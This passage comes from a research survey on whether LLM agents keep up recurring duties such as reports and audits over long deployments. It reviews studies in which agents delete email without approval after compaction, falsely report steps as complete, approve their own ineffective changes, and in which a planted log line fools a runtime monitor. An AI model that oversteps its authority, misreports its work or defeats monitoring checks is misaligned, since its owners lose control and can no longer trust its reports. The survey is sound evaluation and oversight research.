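None of these tests includes the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. AgentTime comes closest because it includes direct predecessors of both. The newest model is GPT-5.4 in PM-Bench and SentinelBench, and GPT-5.2 in TriggerBench. Even the November 2026 memory method used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The exact scores are probably out of date, but the false alarms may persist in newer models, since GPT-5.2 raised more of them than the older GPT-4o even though it missed far fewer reminders.

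The tests are also short compared with a deployment of several months. In PM-Bench's 80 steps, the server agent would have time for only six log audits at 12-step intervals. AgentTime includes requests of up to 60 hours, but each is for one continuous piece of work. SentinelBench stops when the agent reports success, so it doesn't test whether the agent would resume watching afterwards, as a standing duty requires.

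PM-Bench comes closest to testing repeated duties, but it treats each day's routines as new tasks. If the agent hasn't taken its medication by the end of Monday, the scorer records a miss, and Tuesday's medication is a new task. Because missed tasks don't carry over, the test can't show whether an agent would catch up on one or how long a gap might grow. Liu and Gabriel also don't report a separate score for the 28 routines.

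A high F1 score can therefore hide starvation. Suppose an agent never performs a routine that falls due once a day, but does every other task in the week perfectly. It completes 74 of the 81 tasks with no false alarms, for an F1 of 95.5%. An agent that misses seven unrelated tasks, one on each day, gets the same score, though it may have no lasting fault.

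## How duties are lost, skipped or performed in form only

Suppose an owner finds that the server agent has not audited its logs for two months. Any of four failures could have caused this, and each leaves different traces and needs a different fix.

| Failure | What went wrong with the audit | What the owner finds |
|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | The agent woke up, but nothing in its context mentioned audits | Ordinary runs in which audits never come up |
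| Missing wake-up | The job that should have started the audit never ran | No run at the time the audit was due |
| Neglect | The agent had the instruction in its context and did not follow it | A run that loaded the instruction but contains no audit |
| Performance in form only | The agent wrote findings without properly reading the logs | Findings on file that the logs contradict |

These failures need different fixes. Repeating an instruction won't help if the job never starts, and a better timer won't help if the agent writes findings without reading the logs it was meant to check. Researchers have studied lost instructions most closely, but mainly with rules about how to work or what not to do rather than duties due on a schedule.

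### Instructions that drop out of the summary

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what compaction loses in 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. A language model listed the constraints that users had set before a compaction, 269 in all, and a model acting as judge checked whether the next summary still contained each one. The summaries kept 81% of them, but some kinds survived much better than others:

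| Kind of constraint | What it covers | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | What to build | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | How to work | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Using a judge from another model family raised the measured overall loss from 19% to 24.5%, so the exact rates are uncertain. "Audit the logs every six hours" would count as a process instruction because it specifies how the agent should work.

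Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. To continue building a website, for example, it needs to know that the site must have a search box. It can continue without knowing that the user wanted the tests run before every change, but then it won't work the way the user wanted.

An agent can use files on disk to recover a feature requirement lost in compaction. If the summary leaves out the search box, the agent can open the code, find the half-built search page and work out what the user asked for. It can't work out from the code when to run the tests, so it can't recover that instruction if it existed only in the conversation. Findings from earlier log audits may still be on disk, but an agent that has forgotten about audits has no reason to open them. Process instructions therefore belong in a file that the software reloads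 after every compaction.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy. Three rules prohibited them from going online, copying the original, or wrapping it in new code and presenting it as their own. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although few runs lasted that long. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely returns. These omissions occurred even though the agents were explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

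Those runs lasted hours, but an agent that keeps one session going for months could compact its context hundreds of times. An agent that starts each job in a fresh session with a complete prompt avoids the problem. An agent can also lose instructions without its main work getting noticeably worse. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, task scores barely changed for the two large-context models that compacted often enough to compare. Similarly, the server agent could lose every instruction about audits and still repair servers competently.

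Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions into long histories and tested several ways of compacting them. One example, "show me the draft before sending anything from now on", resembles a recurring duty because it applies again to every email. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, though that average includes two simple methods that kept almost none, one of which retains only the five most recent turns. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of history. Many of the histories joined unrelated conversations, which probably made an instruction from the beginning look out of date. But losses were also heavy in a separate test with 126 constraints from real software projects, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

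More instructions survived in shorter histories, with about 90% surviving in 10,000-token sessions in which an agent used tools. The most effective remedy was to collect instructions in a separate list and attach it to each new summary, which kept over 90% of them in all three types of history.

### What agents do once a rule has gone

Wang and colleagues based one experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted email. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted email without approval afterwards in 30 of them.

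The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction. The experiment shows that compaction can cause such an accident, but it does not show that compaction caused the original one.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test with nine rules and seven models. In each session, the model was given a rule, did ordinary work until the software compacted the history, and was then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5.

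Chen then edited the summaries to check that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when its summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1's good record came from its summaries. It broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model. An owner who carefully tests the working model but lets another model write the summaries could therefore miss the main risk.

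Compaction increased violations of the organisation's own rules most, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models tend to follow general safety rules even when nobody states them, but they have to be told about a company's own arrangements, and most standing duties are arrangements of this kind. One of Chen's rules specified the channel for status reports and prohibited email. After compaction, the models emailed the report in 43% of sessions. An agent can thus keep performing a duty after losing the details that made it useful, and the operations team may never see a report that went to the wrong place.

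In a smaller test with three models, the effect of compaction also depended on where the rule first appeared. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 points when it came from a memory entry. Storing a duty in the agent's memory therefore offers little protection if the software loads the entry once and then compacts it. Reinserting the rule after every compaction took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations.

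In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated office and technical jobs, such as sorting a mailbox without authority to delete messages. They included the limits on the agent's authority in some summaries and left them out of others. No agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation when the limits were included, but 87% of runs ended in one when they were omitted. Time pressure alone had little effect. Because Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, the 87% measures what happens after limits are lost, not how often summaries lose them. Salle and colleagues' 36.8% for scope exclusions is a better guide to that frequency.

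Losing a duty is probably worse than losing a prohibition. An agent that has lost a prohibition breaks it only if an opportunity arises and its usual habits don't stop it, which is why many of the agents in these tests still behaved well, but one that has lost a duty fails every time the duty falls due, unless it would have done the work anyway. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a duty that agents did not perform unprompted. In sessions with an instruction file, coding agents had to begin every function with a certain comment. In sessions without the file, they wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment. A status report is less arbitrary, and a model might well write one unprompted after a large repair, but it is much less likely to start auditing its logs every six hours.

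### Required and forbidden behaviour over 25 turns

Instructions can also lose their force while they remain in the context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that this mostly affects prohibitions, which would be good news for standing duties. Each model read a file of formatting rules at the start of a software-debugging conversation. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number. Five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Gamage recorded compliance with each individual rule for four models:

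| Model | Included the incident number, turn 5 → turn 25 | Avoided bullet points, turn 5 → turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 73% → 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 60% → 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 37% → 100% | 77% → 63% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The contrast between requirements and prohibitions is clearest in Mistral's model, but not every required item persisted. Qwen 3.5 ended no more than 47% of its replies with the required audit tag at any length tested. Nemotron was unreliable with the tag and the incident number early on. Most prohibitions held up well. The bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87% of replies throughout. Much of the reported decay therefore comes from the ban on bullet points.

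A marker required in every reply also has an advantage that a weekly duty lacks. By turn 25, a model that has always included the incident number has many examples of it in its own earlier replies, and may simply continue the pattern. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from any difference in how models treat requirements and prohibitions. An agent that reports once a week may have written thousands of messages since its last report, or may be working in a session that contains no reports. A weekly report is like the ban on bullet points in that complying with it leaves almost nothing in the recent text for the model to imitate. If models do copy their recent behaviour, the long run of messages without a report could even make the next report less likely.

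### Wake-ups that never come

Shapira and colleagues report that scheduled jobs often failed to fire, and that some of their agents had no working scheduled jobs at all for the first few days. They don't say how many jobs were missed, so the failure rate is unknown. Failures were also easier to notice in this trial than they would be with an agent left unattended over a holiday, because twenty researchers were interacting with the agents.

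An agent may also fail to wake up because nobody scheduled it to. The agents in the trial could have added recurring tasks to their checklists or created scheduled jobs, but they rarely did, even when told to act independently. Shapira and colleagues considered whether the faulty scheduler was to blame, but after upgrading the software they still saw no agent set up such a routine without explicit instructions. An owner who says "keep me informed" and assumes the agent will create a weekly job may therefore never receive a report. These agents ran Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, and newer models may be better at this.

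A single scheduling fault can stop more duties when the owner schedules them together. If one heartbeat prompts the server agent to consider all four of its duties, a broken heartbeat stops all four. If each duty has its own scheduled job, a fault in one leaves the others running, and the agent might then discover during its weekly audit that the status reports have stopped. But the audit is itself a scheduled job, so a fault in the whole scheduler would stop it too. Something outside the agent has to check that each run starts and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

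### Skipping a duty while the instruction is in view

McMillan's study shows how often agents can neglect a simple instruction that the software reliably loads. It covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which agents wrote over 16,000 functions. In most sessions, a standing file contained a one-line instruction to put a specific comment at the start of every function the agent wrote or changed. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, typically followed it for only 60% to 68% of functions.

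The file's length, the instruction's position in it and a contradictory instruction in another file made no detectable difference to compliance. The job mattered more, with compliance above 80% in short jobs that needed only one or two functions but 45% in a job that reworked an existing page layout. Compliance also tended to fall as sessions went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, and agents that left the comment out typically first did so around the fourth function. In one job, compliance in a common type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% late in the session. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, and one of the three longer jobs showed no steady fall, so the finding needs replication. Still, these agents stopped complying even with plenty of their own correct examples in view, so repetition alone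 does not keep a required behaviour going.

Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran in a newer version of the software, so the improvement may not be due to the model. An 82% success rate would be low for a status report. If the server agent missed each report independently 18% of the time, it would miss about one a day on a four-hourly schedule, and two in a row about every five days. If misses became more likely as a session went on, as McMillan's results suggest, they would cluster and leave longer gaps between reports.

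Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment also tested whether the agent would neglect an instruction it had just been given. In another 100 sessions that began from the same summaries, the first message after compaction repeated the instruction not to act without permission. The agent still deleted email in 13 of them. Some of the summaries had recast the job as deleting unwanted email, and the agent sometimes followed that description instead of the repeated instruction. An owner who restates a lost duty should therefore also check that the summary doesn't describe the agent's job in a way that conflicts with that duty.

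Neither study shows that the agents deliberately ignored the instruction. They may have overlooked it, much as GPT-4o in TriggerBench could say where the cello was but didn't give the reminder. Awareness is clearer when an agent writes down what it has left undone. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 5 to 15 programming steps, each with a limit of two to four hours and checked by mostly hidden tests. Zeng and colleagues examined a sample of 2,157 final reports and found that in 26% of failed steps, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with 66 minutes left.

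The agents in those cases knew the work was incomplete, but it is less clear why they stopped. Some may have judged the remaining problem too hard, though that explanation is more plausible for a cryptographic library than for a weekly status report. These were also one-off jobs with someone waiting for the result, so we can't take the 26% as the rate at which agents would skip a routine duty. The finding that spare time didn't ensure completion still applies to routine duties, though. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. Giving the server agent more time for its audits might therefore change little if it stops as soon as it considers the work good enough.

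When an agent skips a duty but reports the omission, the owner can at least respond. If the agent writes "I did not audit the logs this week" in its report, the operations team can order an audit that afternoon.

### False reports of completion

In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems. Shapira and colleagues saw the same thing in their laboratory, where agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An owner who collects only completion messages cannot tell these failures from successes.

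Part of the 52% reflects strict marking. Zeng and colleagues gave a step no credit if it failed a single check, so some of the work reported as complete may have been nearly complete. Even so, the agents' reports were a poor guide to whether a step had passed. Across all models, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of the steps that an agent reported as complete without mentioning any shortcomings.

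| Model | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed when the agent reported completion without reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. But even with Claude Opus 5.5, a quarter of the steps reported as complete had failed.

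Many of the false reports may have been honest mistakes. Agents typically stopped once their own tests or the published ones passed, and an agent that misreads a requirement will write a test with the same misreading. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every published test for a page-layout program but handled one type of element incorrectly. The published tests included 2 cases of that type, and the hidden tests included 22. An agent auditing its logs can likewise miss errors by searching only for the ones it expects.

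In other cases, the agent had seen the fault. A DeepSeek model got an invalid value where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the previous version of the code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another job, Claude Fable 5.1's own checking tool flagged 11 problems, which the agent judged acceptable. For an owner, this is the most worrying pattern in an audit, because the agent notices a warning sign and doesn't report it.

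Agents did better when they checked their work against something they hadn't produced. One Claude Opus 5.5 run passed a network-security step after building an independent test program and fixing the faults it revealed. Before sending its status report, the server agent could likewise check it against the monitoring system's record of failed services.

### When an agent grades its own work

In a log audit, an agent judges its own past conduct. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well an agent does this repeatedly. In each cycle, the agent changed a website's sign-up pages to attract more customers, and a simulation it couldn't see counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

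In one arrangement, the agent approved every change it made, so the website kept them all. Average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to 77 by the sixth cycle, though the agent had recorded six successive improvements. It began with obvious improvements, such as removing unnecessary steps, then added customer testimonials and similar features, which sounded sensible but reduced sign-ups.

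Park and Choi then had a stronger model approve or reject the changes. It read the new files in full and compared them with the current version. It could see its earlier verdicts but not the sign-up figures. It accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. Its arguments were often good marketing advice that was wrong for these simulated customers.

The same judge made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting a visible checklist, with items such as including an email field and using between 40 and 80 words. The agent still approved its own work unreliably on this task, and half the changes it accepted achieved nothing. A separate reviewer can therefore fix some kinds of self-grading, but only when it can see the evidence of success. For the server agent, a reviewer could use the record of opened files to check whether an audit covered every log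 since the previous one, but checking that last night's backup works requires restoring it.

This was a small pilot with one agent model and three repetitions of each arrangement, so the percentages are rough. Park and Choi began it after seeing a similar pattern in a real web service, where an agent ran 61 cycles over six weeks. While the agent judged its own progress and got credit for producing analysis, it accepted every cycle it evaluated, but the service's results stagnated. The agent's behaviour changed once a separate program began checking real outcomes. This is a single case, reported by the same researchers who later tested the explanation. Among these studies, it is the closest example of a recurring duty performed in form only, since the agent kept producing the scheduled output while its work no longer improved the results.

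### What users report, and what nobody has counted

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for failures. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't want, and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions made up 13.0%, and false claims to have done something 10.3%.

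None of the categories concerns recurring duties, but this doesn't mean such failures are rare. Most of the posts came from communities where people use agents for programming, which usually involves jobs that end. Mittal and colleagues also excluded complaints about infrastructure, so a post about a scheduled job that never started might not have counted. And people can report only what they notice, and a weekly summary that stops arriving is easier to miss than a deleted folder.

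A follow-up study with 73 experienced users supports that last point. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure unprompted, their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. When participants were shown written examples, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. They also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. Asking owners whether their agents have ever dropped a duty would therefore probably undercount such failures.

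None of these studies measures how often deployed agents miss a recurring duty such as a weekly report, how long the gaps last, or which of the four failures causes most of them. The compaction studies show that instructions disappear and that agents then behave differently, but they don't follow a scheduled duty for months to see whether it resumes. Measuring these gaps would require a record of every time a duty fell due in a deployment, including whether the run started, whether the instruction was in the agent's context, and whether evidence from outside the agent confirmed the work.

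## Checking from a finite record that no duty starves

Suppose the company keeps a complete record of the server agent's first 30 days, including every run, report and answer from the engineer. The last log audit took place yesterday. The company can't conclude from this record that the agent will keep auditing. The conclusions it can draw depend on how the owner wrote the rule and how many audits fell due in the month.

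### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor that reads a trace as it grows usually gives one of three verdicts. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) define the verdict as "true" if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. They read "?" as meaning that there is no verdict yet and that more observation might supply one.

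For "send a report some day", the monitor outputs "?" until the first report and "true" from then on. For "never delete a backup", it outputs "?" until the first deletion and "false" from then on. For GF report, which requires infinitely many reports, it always outputs "?", because any finite record can continue with a report at every step, which makes the formula true, or with permanent silence, which makes it false. This makes precise Dijkstra's complaint that nobody could detect a breach of such a promise.

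Researchers call a formula monitorable if observation can settle it, but their definitions differ. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) requires only that some finite record would settle the formula. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a verdict must remain reachable whatever has happened so far. The rule "report infinitely often" (GF report) fails both tests, because no finite record can settle it. The rule "report at the second step, or else report infinitely often" passes the first test because a report at step 2 settles it, but fails the second because an agent that misses step 2 is left with only GF report.

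Some tools return a definite answer for GF report anyway, by making an assumption about what follows the record. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks finished runs by adding a final state that repeats forever with no further events. That suits its purpose of finding security violations in tasks that end, but it makes GF report false for every record, even that of an agent that reported hourly for a year. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a temporal logic for finite traces, in which nothing follows the last step, so GF report is true exactly when the last step was a report. An owner who gets a "true" or "false" for GF report should find out which convention produced it.

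A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict on several duties together before it can reach one on any of them alone. Amjad and colleagues give the formula "a happens some day, or not-a happens some day", which is true before anything has happened, although each half is still undecided. The same can happen with deadlines. In the earlier earliest-deadline example, the agent reached step 23 with a check-in, a repair and a report all due by step 25. Each rule was still undecided, but an agent that does one job per step could no longer satisfy all three. A monitor that compares the deadlines could report this at step 23, two steps before any deadline passed.

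### One timer per duty

With a time limit, the verdict can become "false", because four silent steps are enough to break a four-step limit. It still can't become "true", since the agent might fail later. For that, the owner also has to limit the period the claim covers. "No gap between reports exceeded two hours during the first 30 days" is either true or false by the end of day 30. An evaluation can only support claims of this kind.

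The monitor for the server agent needs one timer per duty. With half-hour steps, the limits are:

| Timer | Limit | What resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Status report | 2 hours | The operations team's system receives a report |
| Human check-in | 3 hours | The engineer's answer arrives |
| Permission renewal | 4 hours, or the current expiry time if sooner | The permission service issues a later expiry time |
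| Log audit | 6 hours | Findings arrive that cover every log entry since the last audit |

Once a minute, the monitor compares each timer with its limit. If a timer has passed its limit, the monitor records a breach, alerts the owner and keeps counting until the agent performs the duty. If the limit is two hours and reports arrive at 10:00 and 12:40, the alarm sounds just after 12:00, the monitor records a gap of 2 hours 40 minutes, and the next report is due by 14:40. If the agent crashes at 10:05, the alarm still sounds just after 12:00, because the clock runs outside the agent.

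Renewal needs extra care because permissions can have different lifetimes. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) addresses the same problem in a driving simulation, where the time allowed for each decision depends on the request. The logic it considered accepts only constant limits, so its software calculates each deadline when the request arrives and logs it. The monitor then only has to compare two times. The server agent's monitor can similarly copy the expiry time from each permission.

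The check-in needs two counts because the engineer may be away. The first is the number of hours since the engineer last answered, which shows how long the agent has worked without supervision. The second is the number of hours when the engineer was online but the agent didn't ask, which shows whether the agent was at fault.

The events that reset the timers should come from a source that the agent doesn't control. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board that agents use to hand each other work. In one deployment, three of 16 delegated jobs ended in errors, but the board listed all three as done because the software set that status whenever a worker stopped for any reason. A timer that relied on that status would have reset after each failure.

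An attacker may also be able to write a convincing entry. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested a monitor that trusted a payee or email recipient if the name had appeared earlier in a suitably formatted field. Planting one line made the monitor pass 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged, and 99% of such office runs. The attack failed when the monitor accepted only names returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, and this change lost no detections and added no false alarms. For the server agent, an intruder who can write "audit completed" into a log should not be able to reset the audit timer.

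### Measuring the worst duty

Over 30 days, the server agent's duties fall due 900 times: 360 reports, 240 check-ins, 180 renewals and 120 audits. The two agents below each perform 804 of them on time, or 89.3%.

| Duty (limit) | Agent A: missed | Agent A: longest gap | Agent B: missed | Agent B: longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report (4 steps) | 38 | 8 steps | 0 | 4 steps |
| Check-in (6 steps) | 26 | 12 steps | 0 | 6 steps |
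| Renewal (8 steps) | 19 | 16 steps | 0 | 8 steps |
| Audit (12 steps) | 13 | 24 steps | 96 | 1,152 steps so far |

Agent A is unreliable at everything but never misses the same duty twice in a row. Agent B stopped auditing after day six. Dividing each duty's longest gap by its limit makes the duties comparable. The ratio is 2 for each of A's duties and 96 for B's audits. An evaluation should report the highest ratio first, because averaging lets frequent duties hide failures in rare ones. For example, an agent with one hourly, one daily and one weekly duty can skip the weekly one every time and still complete 750 of 754 instances in 30 days, or 99.5%.

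When finding a duty's longest gap, an evaluator must include the gap still open when the record ends. An evaluator who measures only between successive audits misses the longer gap after Agent B's last audit and gets a maximum of 12 steps, exactly the limit. The time from deployment to the first time the agent performs the duty also counts, because otherwise a duty the agent never started would have no gaps.

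The late rate is the share of instances that the agent performed after the limit or not at all. It distinguishes an agent that was once three hours late with a report from one that is ten minutes late every time, and the two need different remedies.

The evaluator should also count the times the agent performed a duty when it wasn't needed, which PM-Bench scores as false alarms. An agent that audited its logs at every step would have the shortest possible gaps between audits but would never repair a server. For check-ins, the evaluator should measure how much of the engineer's time the unneeded ones took.

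Finally, the evaluation should say how many performances independent evidence confirmed, how many it contradicted and how many nobody could check. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, built an auditor for office agents that keeps the last group separate by reporting "unknown" when it can't establish whether an agent's sources are up to date. The evaluator can then recalculate the longest gap using only confirmed performances. If an agent files audit findings every six hours but reads the logs only on Mondays, its longest gap is 12 steps if every filing counts as an audit, but 336 steps if only filings backed by a new log read count.

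An all-or-nothing score can mislead in the opposite direction. Xiao and colleagues checked customer-service conversations and counted a task as reliable only if the agent completed it four times without breaking any rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains. Nearly all its successful conversations broke one rule, which forbade writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it scored 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

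### What a clean month proves

Suppose the agent misses nothing in 30 days. If every instance has the same chance p of being missed, independently of the others, the probability of n instances without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n.

| Duty falls due | Instances in 30 days | Upper bound on the miss rate |
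|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 720 | 0.4% |
| Every 2 hours | 360 | 0.8% |
| Every 6 hours | 120 | 2.5% |
| Every day | 30 | 9.5% |
| Every week | 4 | 53% |

A clean month is therefore strong evidence about an hourly duty but almost none about a weekly one. An agent that skipped its weekly duty slightly more often than not would still have a clean month about once in 20 tries. Lowering the bound on the weekly miss rate to 5% takes 59 clean weeks, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, or nearly six years. The owner could instead run 75 copies for four weeks each, but that would only test the first four weeks of deployment. Even the hourly duty's bound of 0.4% allows about 36 misses a year.

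Hunt and colleagues propose that evaluations give the denominator for every percentage and flag any rate based on fewer than about 100 runs.

The calculation also doesn't measure the risk of starvation. A duty can stop for good only once in each deployment, so 720 hourly reports from one 30-day deployment count as a single observation of whether it stops. If the chance of stopping is the same every day, that observation shows with 95% confidence only that the duty lasts at least ten days on average. A duty that lasts 30 days on average would get through a 30-day test about 37% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the chance of starvation within 30 days is below 5%, the owner needs 59 separate 30-day deployments in which the duty survives, however often it falls due.

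### When neglect grows with the context

The table's bounds assume that the agent is as likely to miss a duty on day 30 as on day 1. McMillan's coding agents did not fit this assumption. They followed their instruction less often as sessions went on. Suppose an hourly report has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being missed at first, and that chance doubles every five days as the context fills with old work. The agent has about a 58% chance of missing no reports in the first month, and if it misses none, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the chance of a miss. By day 60 it misses one report in five, and by day 72 it misses them all.

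Misses also come in groups. If compaction removes an instruction, the agent may skip every later instance in that session. Suppose the 720 hourly instances come from 30 one-day sessions, and each session either keeps the duty throughout or loses it from the start. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%. Even if the correlation between instances in the same session is only 0.1, the 720 instances are equivalent to about 218 independent ones, and the bound is 1.4%.

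Evaluators should resample or count whole sessions instead of individual instances of the duty. They should also plot the miss rate against context length, the number of compactions and the time since the agent last performed the duty. A rising miss rate is a warning even if there are few misses in total. An agent that starts every job in a fresh session with the same prompt is easier to evaluate, because next month's conditions will resemble this month's.

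### Simulated clocks and compressed schedules

A simulated clock shortens a test by skipping the time an agent spends waiting for the next event. If the agent sleeps 90% of the time, a 30-day test takes three days. A simulated year contains 52 weekly audits, and if the agent performs all of them, the bound on its miss rate falls to 5.6%.

Hunt and colleagues build their proposed benchmark, WaitBench, around such a clock. A second program sends events early, late or twice and introduces faults. A simulated person answers requests after a random delay, and a separate checker inspects the results. One measure is the share of faults that nobody would have noticed within a stated time. WaitBench is still a design, though they have piloted three of its nine kinds of scenario. In one pilot, a language model read the waiting agents' written notes to decide which agents each event concerned. It woke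 no agent wrongly but missed 3.6% of the wake-ups, an error that an exact timer wouldn't make.

A test can advance the clock to skip idle time. But if neglect comes from the thousands of actions the agent takes between audits, the test has to include those actions. Otherwise, it collects hundreds of audits from an agent whose context is always short.

Making the duty itself more frequent causes other problems. Running a weekly audit every hour gives 720 instances in a month, but the agent has done little work since the previous audit, which is still in its context and can be copied. A forgetful agent would probably look more reliable than it is. Compression can also cause failures unrelated to memory. For example, halving the server agent's limits would leave too few steps for all four duties, so even a perfect agent would miss some.

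Some failures follow from events that happen as time passes, such as a certificate expiring after 90 days, an engineer changing jobs or a supplier replacing the model. A tester can simulate these events, but only the ones they think of. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated clock and a simulated person may hide behaviour that appears only with real delays and people. A few deployments in real time would check for this. If they miss duties more often than simulated runs with equally long contexts, the simulation has left something out.

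### A test for the server agent

Existing benchmarks are a poor starting point for such a test. Maldaner and colleagues note that web and computer-use benchmarks generally run each task in one uninterrupted loop with little or no waiting. Kekatos and colleagues found no real timestamps in three collections of recorded agent runs, so nobody can check deadlines against those records. AgentDojo, the largest of the three, also has only one user message per run, which leaves no opportunity for a check-in. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where users reply throughout, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

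A test for the server agent could start from one baseline and change a single factor at a time:

| Factor | Baseline | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of duties | 4 | 2; 12 |
| Time limits | 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps | Audit limit extended to a week |
| Repairs | Waiting at a quarter of steps | Always waiting; required every second step |
| Compactions | One a day | None; ten a day |
| Engineer | Always reachable | Online one hour a day; away for two weeks |

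That makes nine variations. Adding the baseline and one condition that combines the hardest feasible settings gives 11 conditions, or 660 runs at 60 runs each. If no duty starves in any of a condition's 60 runs, the upper bound on the chance of starvation per run is about 5%. The combined condition is included because compaction and heavy work may do more damage together than either does alone.

When the number of duties changes, the limits should change too, so that the duties take up the same share of the agent's time. Otherwise the test could not separate the effects of having more to remember from those of having more to do. Before each run, a program should search for a timetable that meets every limit. No such timetable exists when repairs are required every second step, so in that condition the evaluator should check whether the agent tells its owner this. The three-hour check-in limit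 is also impossible to meet when the engineer is online for only an hour a day, so the evaluator should count missed opportunities instead.

Each run would last 30 simulated days, or 90 for the weekly audit. No finite run can establish starvation in the strict sense, so the test needs a working definition, such as counting a duty as starved if the agent has not performed it for five times its limit when the run ends. To distinguish real audits from those done in form only, the tester would hide known errors in the logs and count how many the audits find. In some extra runs, the tester would disable one scheduled job on day 10 and measure how much time passes before anyone receives an alert.

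To tell whether an agent missed a duty because it lost the instruction, was never woken up, or simply neglected it, the evaluator needs the detailed record described in the last section. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, a session number, an approval number and the state of the system before and after. These fields would be a good basis for the record.

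If a duty starves, running the agent for two more days with no repairs to do could help explain why. If it resumes its audits, other work was probably crowding them out. The tester should ask the agent to list its duties only after those two days, because the question would remind it of them.

Hunt and colleagues suggest keeping the model fixed while changing the software around it. Repeating the test with the software fixed and the model changed would show which of the two an owner should replace.

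### Tools that check agent traces against temporal rules

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Most current tools focus on the order of actions and on prohibitions. They differ in how they treat time:

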